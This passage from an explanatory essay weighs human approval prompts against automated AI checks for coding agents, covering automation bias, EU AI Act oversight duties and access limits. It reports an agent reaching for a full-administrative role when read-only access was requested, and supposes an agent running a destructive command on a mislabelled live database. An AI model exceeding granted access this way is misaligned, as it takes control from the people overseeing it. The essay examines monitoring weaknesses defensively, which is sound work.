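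Reviewing plans and diffs gives people more chance to use such knowledge. They can take their time, compare the work with what they wanted, and run the code.

Experts and software may still overlook the same faults. Experience made no measurable difference to accuracy in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. Suppose that an automated reviewer misses 20 of 100 faulty changes and that experts catch 40% of all faulty changes. Experts would catch 8 of the 20 if their misses were independent of the software's. They might catch 12 if the software missed those changes mostly because it lacked knowledge that the experts had, but only 2 if the changes were hard to understand. A company could find out by giving both the same faulty changes and counting how many both miss, as the tester study did for commands.

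### Objections to relying on software

Almost all the evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Those customers may also have been more productive to begin with. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure can't show that because it includes needless blocks as well as useful ones, just as an approval rate includes careless approvals as well as careful ones.

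The check is also an AI model and may make the same mistakes as the agent. If a settings file labels the shop's live database "test", both could accept the label. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check, which prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action but doesn't correct a false label. Information from another source is more useful. Anthropic's software now looks up the state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and looks up whether the destination is public before an upload of code. It shows the check these results, which a person at a permission prompt may not see.

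People who leave the checking to software may also stop understanding their own systems. This is a weak argument for keeping permission prompts, since a developer learns almost nothing about a project by approving forty test runs. It is a much stronger argument against letting software approve finished code, as GitHub now allows. If nobody has read a change to the password-reset code, the team won't know where to look when a customer reports that a month-old reset link still works.

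### Reasons to review besides finding faults

A review that finds few or no faults can still be worth the time if the reviewer learns how the code works and can repair it later when its author is away. The reviewer has to read the code to learn this, so a ten-second approval doesn't provide the benefit. The experiments with planted faults didn't measure what reviewers learned, so they don't show how large the benefit is.

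People can also judge whether the agent did what they wanted, and they may be good at this even if they are poor at finding bugs. Software can do part of this by comparing the agent's actions with the request. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check flagged the mismatch. But software can't check an action against a requirement that nobody wrote down. For instance, only the shop's developers can decide whether resetting a password should log the customer out on other devices.

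Accountability is harder to defend as a reason for review. Naming a responsible person gives that person a motive to be careful and gives everyone else someone to ask. Green objects that the person named often has the least control over the system. Whether it is fair to hold reviewers responsible depends on what they can do. A reviewer who can block a merge, ask for smaller changes and spend an afternoon on the review can reasonably be held responsible for the result. It is much less reasonable to blame a developer for approving the fortieth prompt of the hour when the employer chose the agent and set the deadline.

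### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Under paragraph 4(b), providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias, the possibility that they will trust its output automatically or too much.

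A provider could probably do much to satisfy that clause with warnings and training materials. The clause doesn't specify how many errors reviewers must catch or require evidence that awareness helps, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a software team, the context includes deadlines and the number of changes awaiting review, which are controlled by the employer rather than the provider.

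Article 14 does not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a law in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas, including recruitment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

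Software development isn't one of the sensitive areas, so an ordinary coding assistant probably falls outside Article 14. Using it at an electricity company wouldn't normally change that, because the draft guidance excludes systems with no direct protective function from the infrastructure category, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. If a developer uses the assistant to build an AI system that ranks job applicants, the oversight duty would apply to the ranking system.

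The status of agents sold for every kind of work is less certain. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that several linked systems, such as agents that supply data to a decision-making system, would count as a single system. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

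### Which decisions to leave to people

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a May meeting of AI developers, government institutes and academics. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents concludes that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them, and that approval of single actions is "already showing strain". The report recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and hard to reverse an action is, along with monitoring, batch review of actions, and help from AI. Much of its evidence for approval fatigue comes from companies that make agents, including Anthropic, so it doesn't independently confirm their account.

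The report would also let developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible if they judge reliability by tests with known faults or by careful audits. If they judge it by the agent's record of approved actions, every fault that reviewers missed will count as a success.

In line with this approach, Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Nobody has measured how well people review these actions. They would answer far fewer prompts, which should reduce habituation, but they might also encounter a rare dangerous command after weeks without a problem.

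The advice also assumes that the user knows when production is at risk. In the password task, the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy, so the developer has no reason to start reviewing. Limits on access work even if no one notices the mistake. Willison, who accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. If the shop gave the agent a password that worked only on the test database, the mistaken command would fail. The developer would have to grant access to the live database as a separate step, and would know what they were approving.
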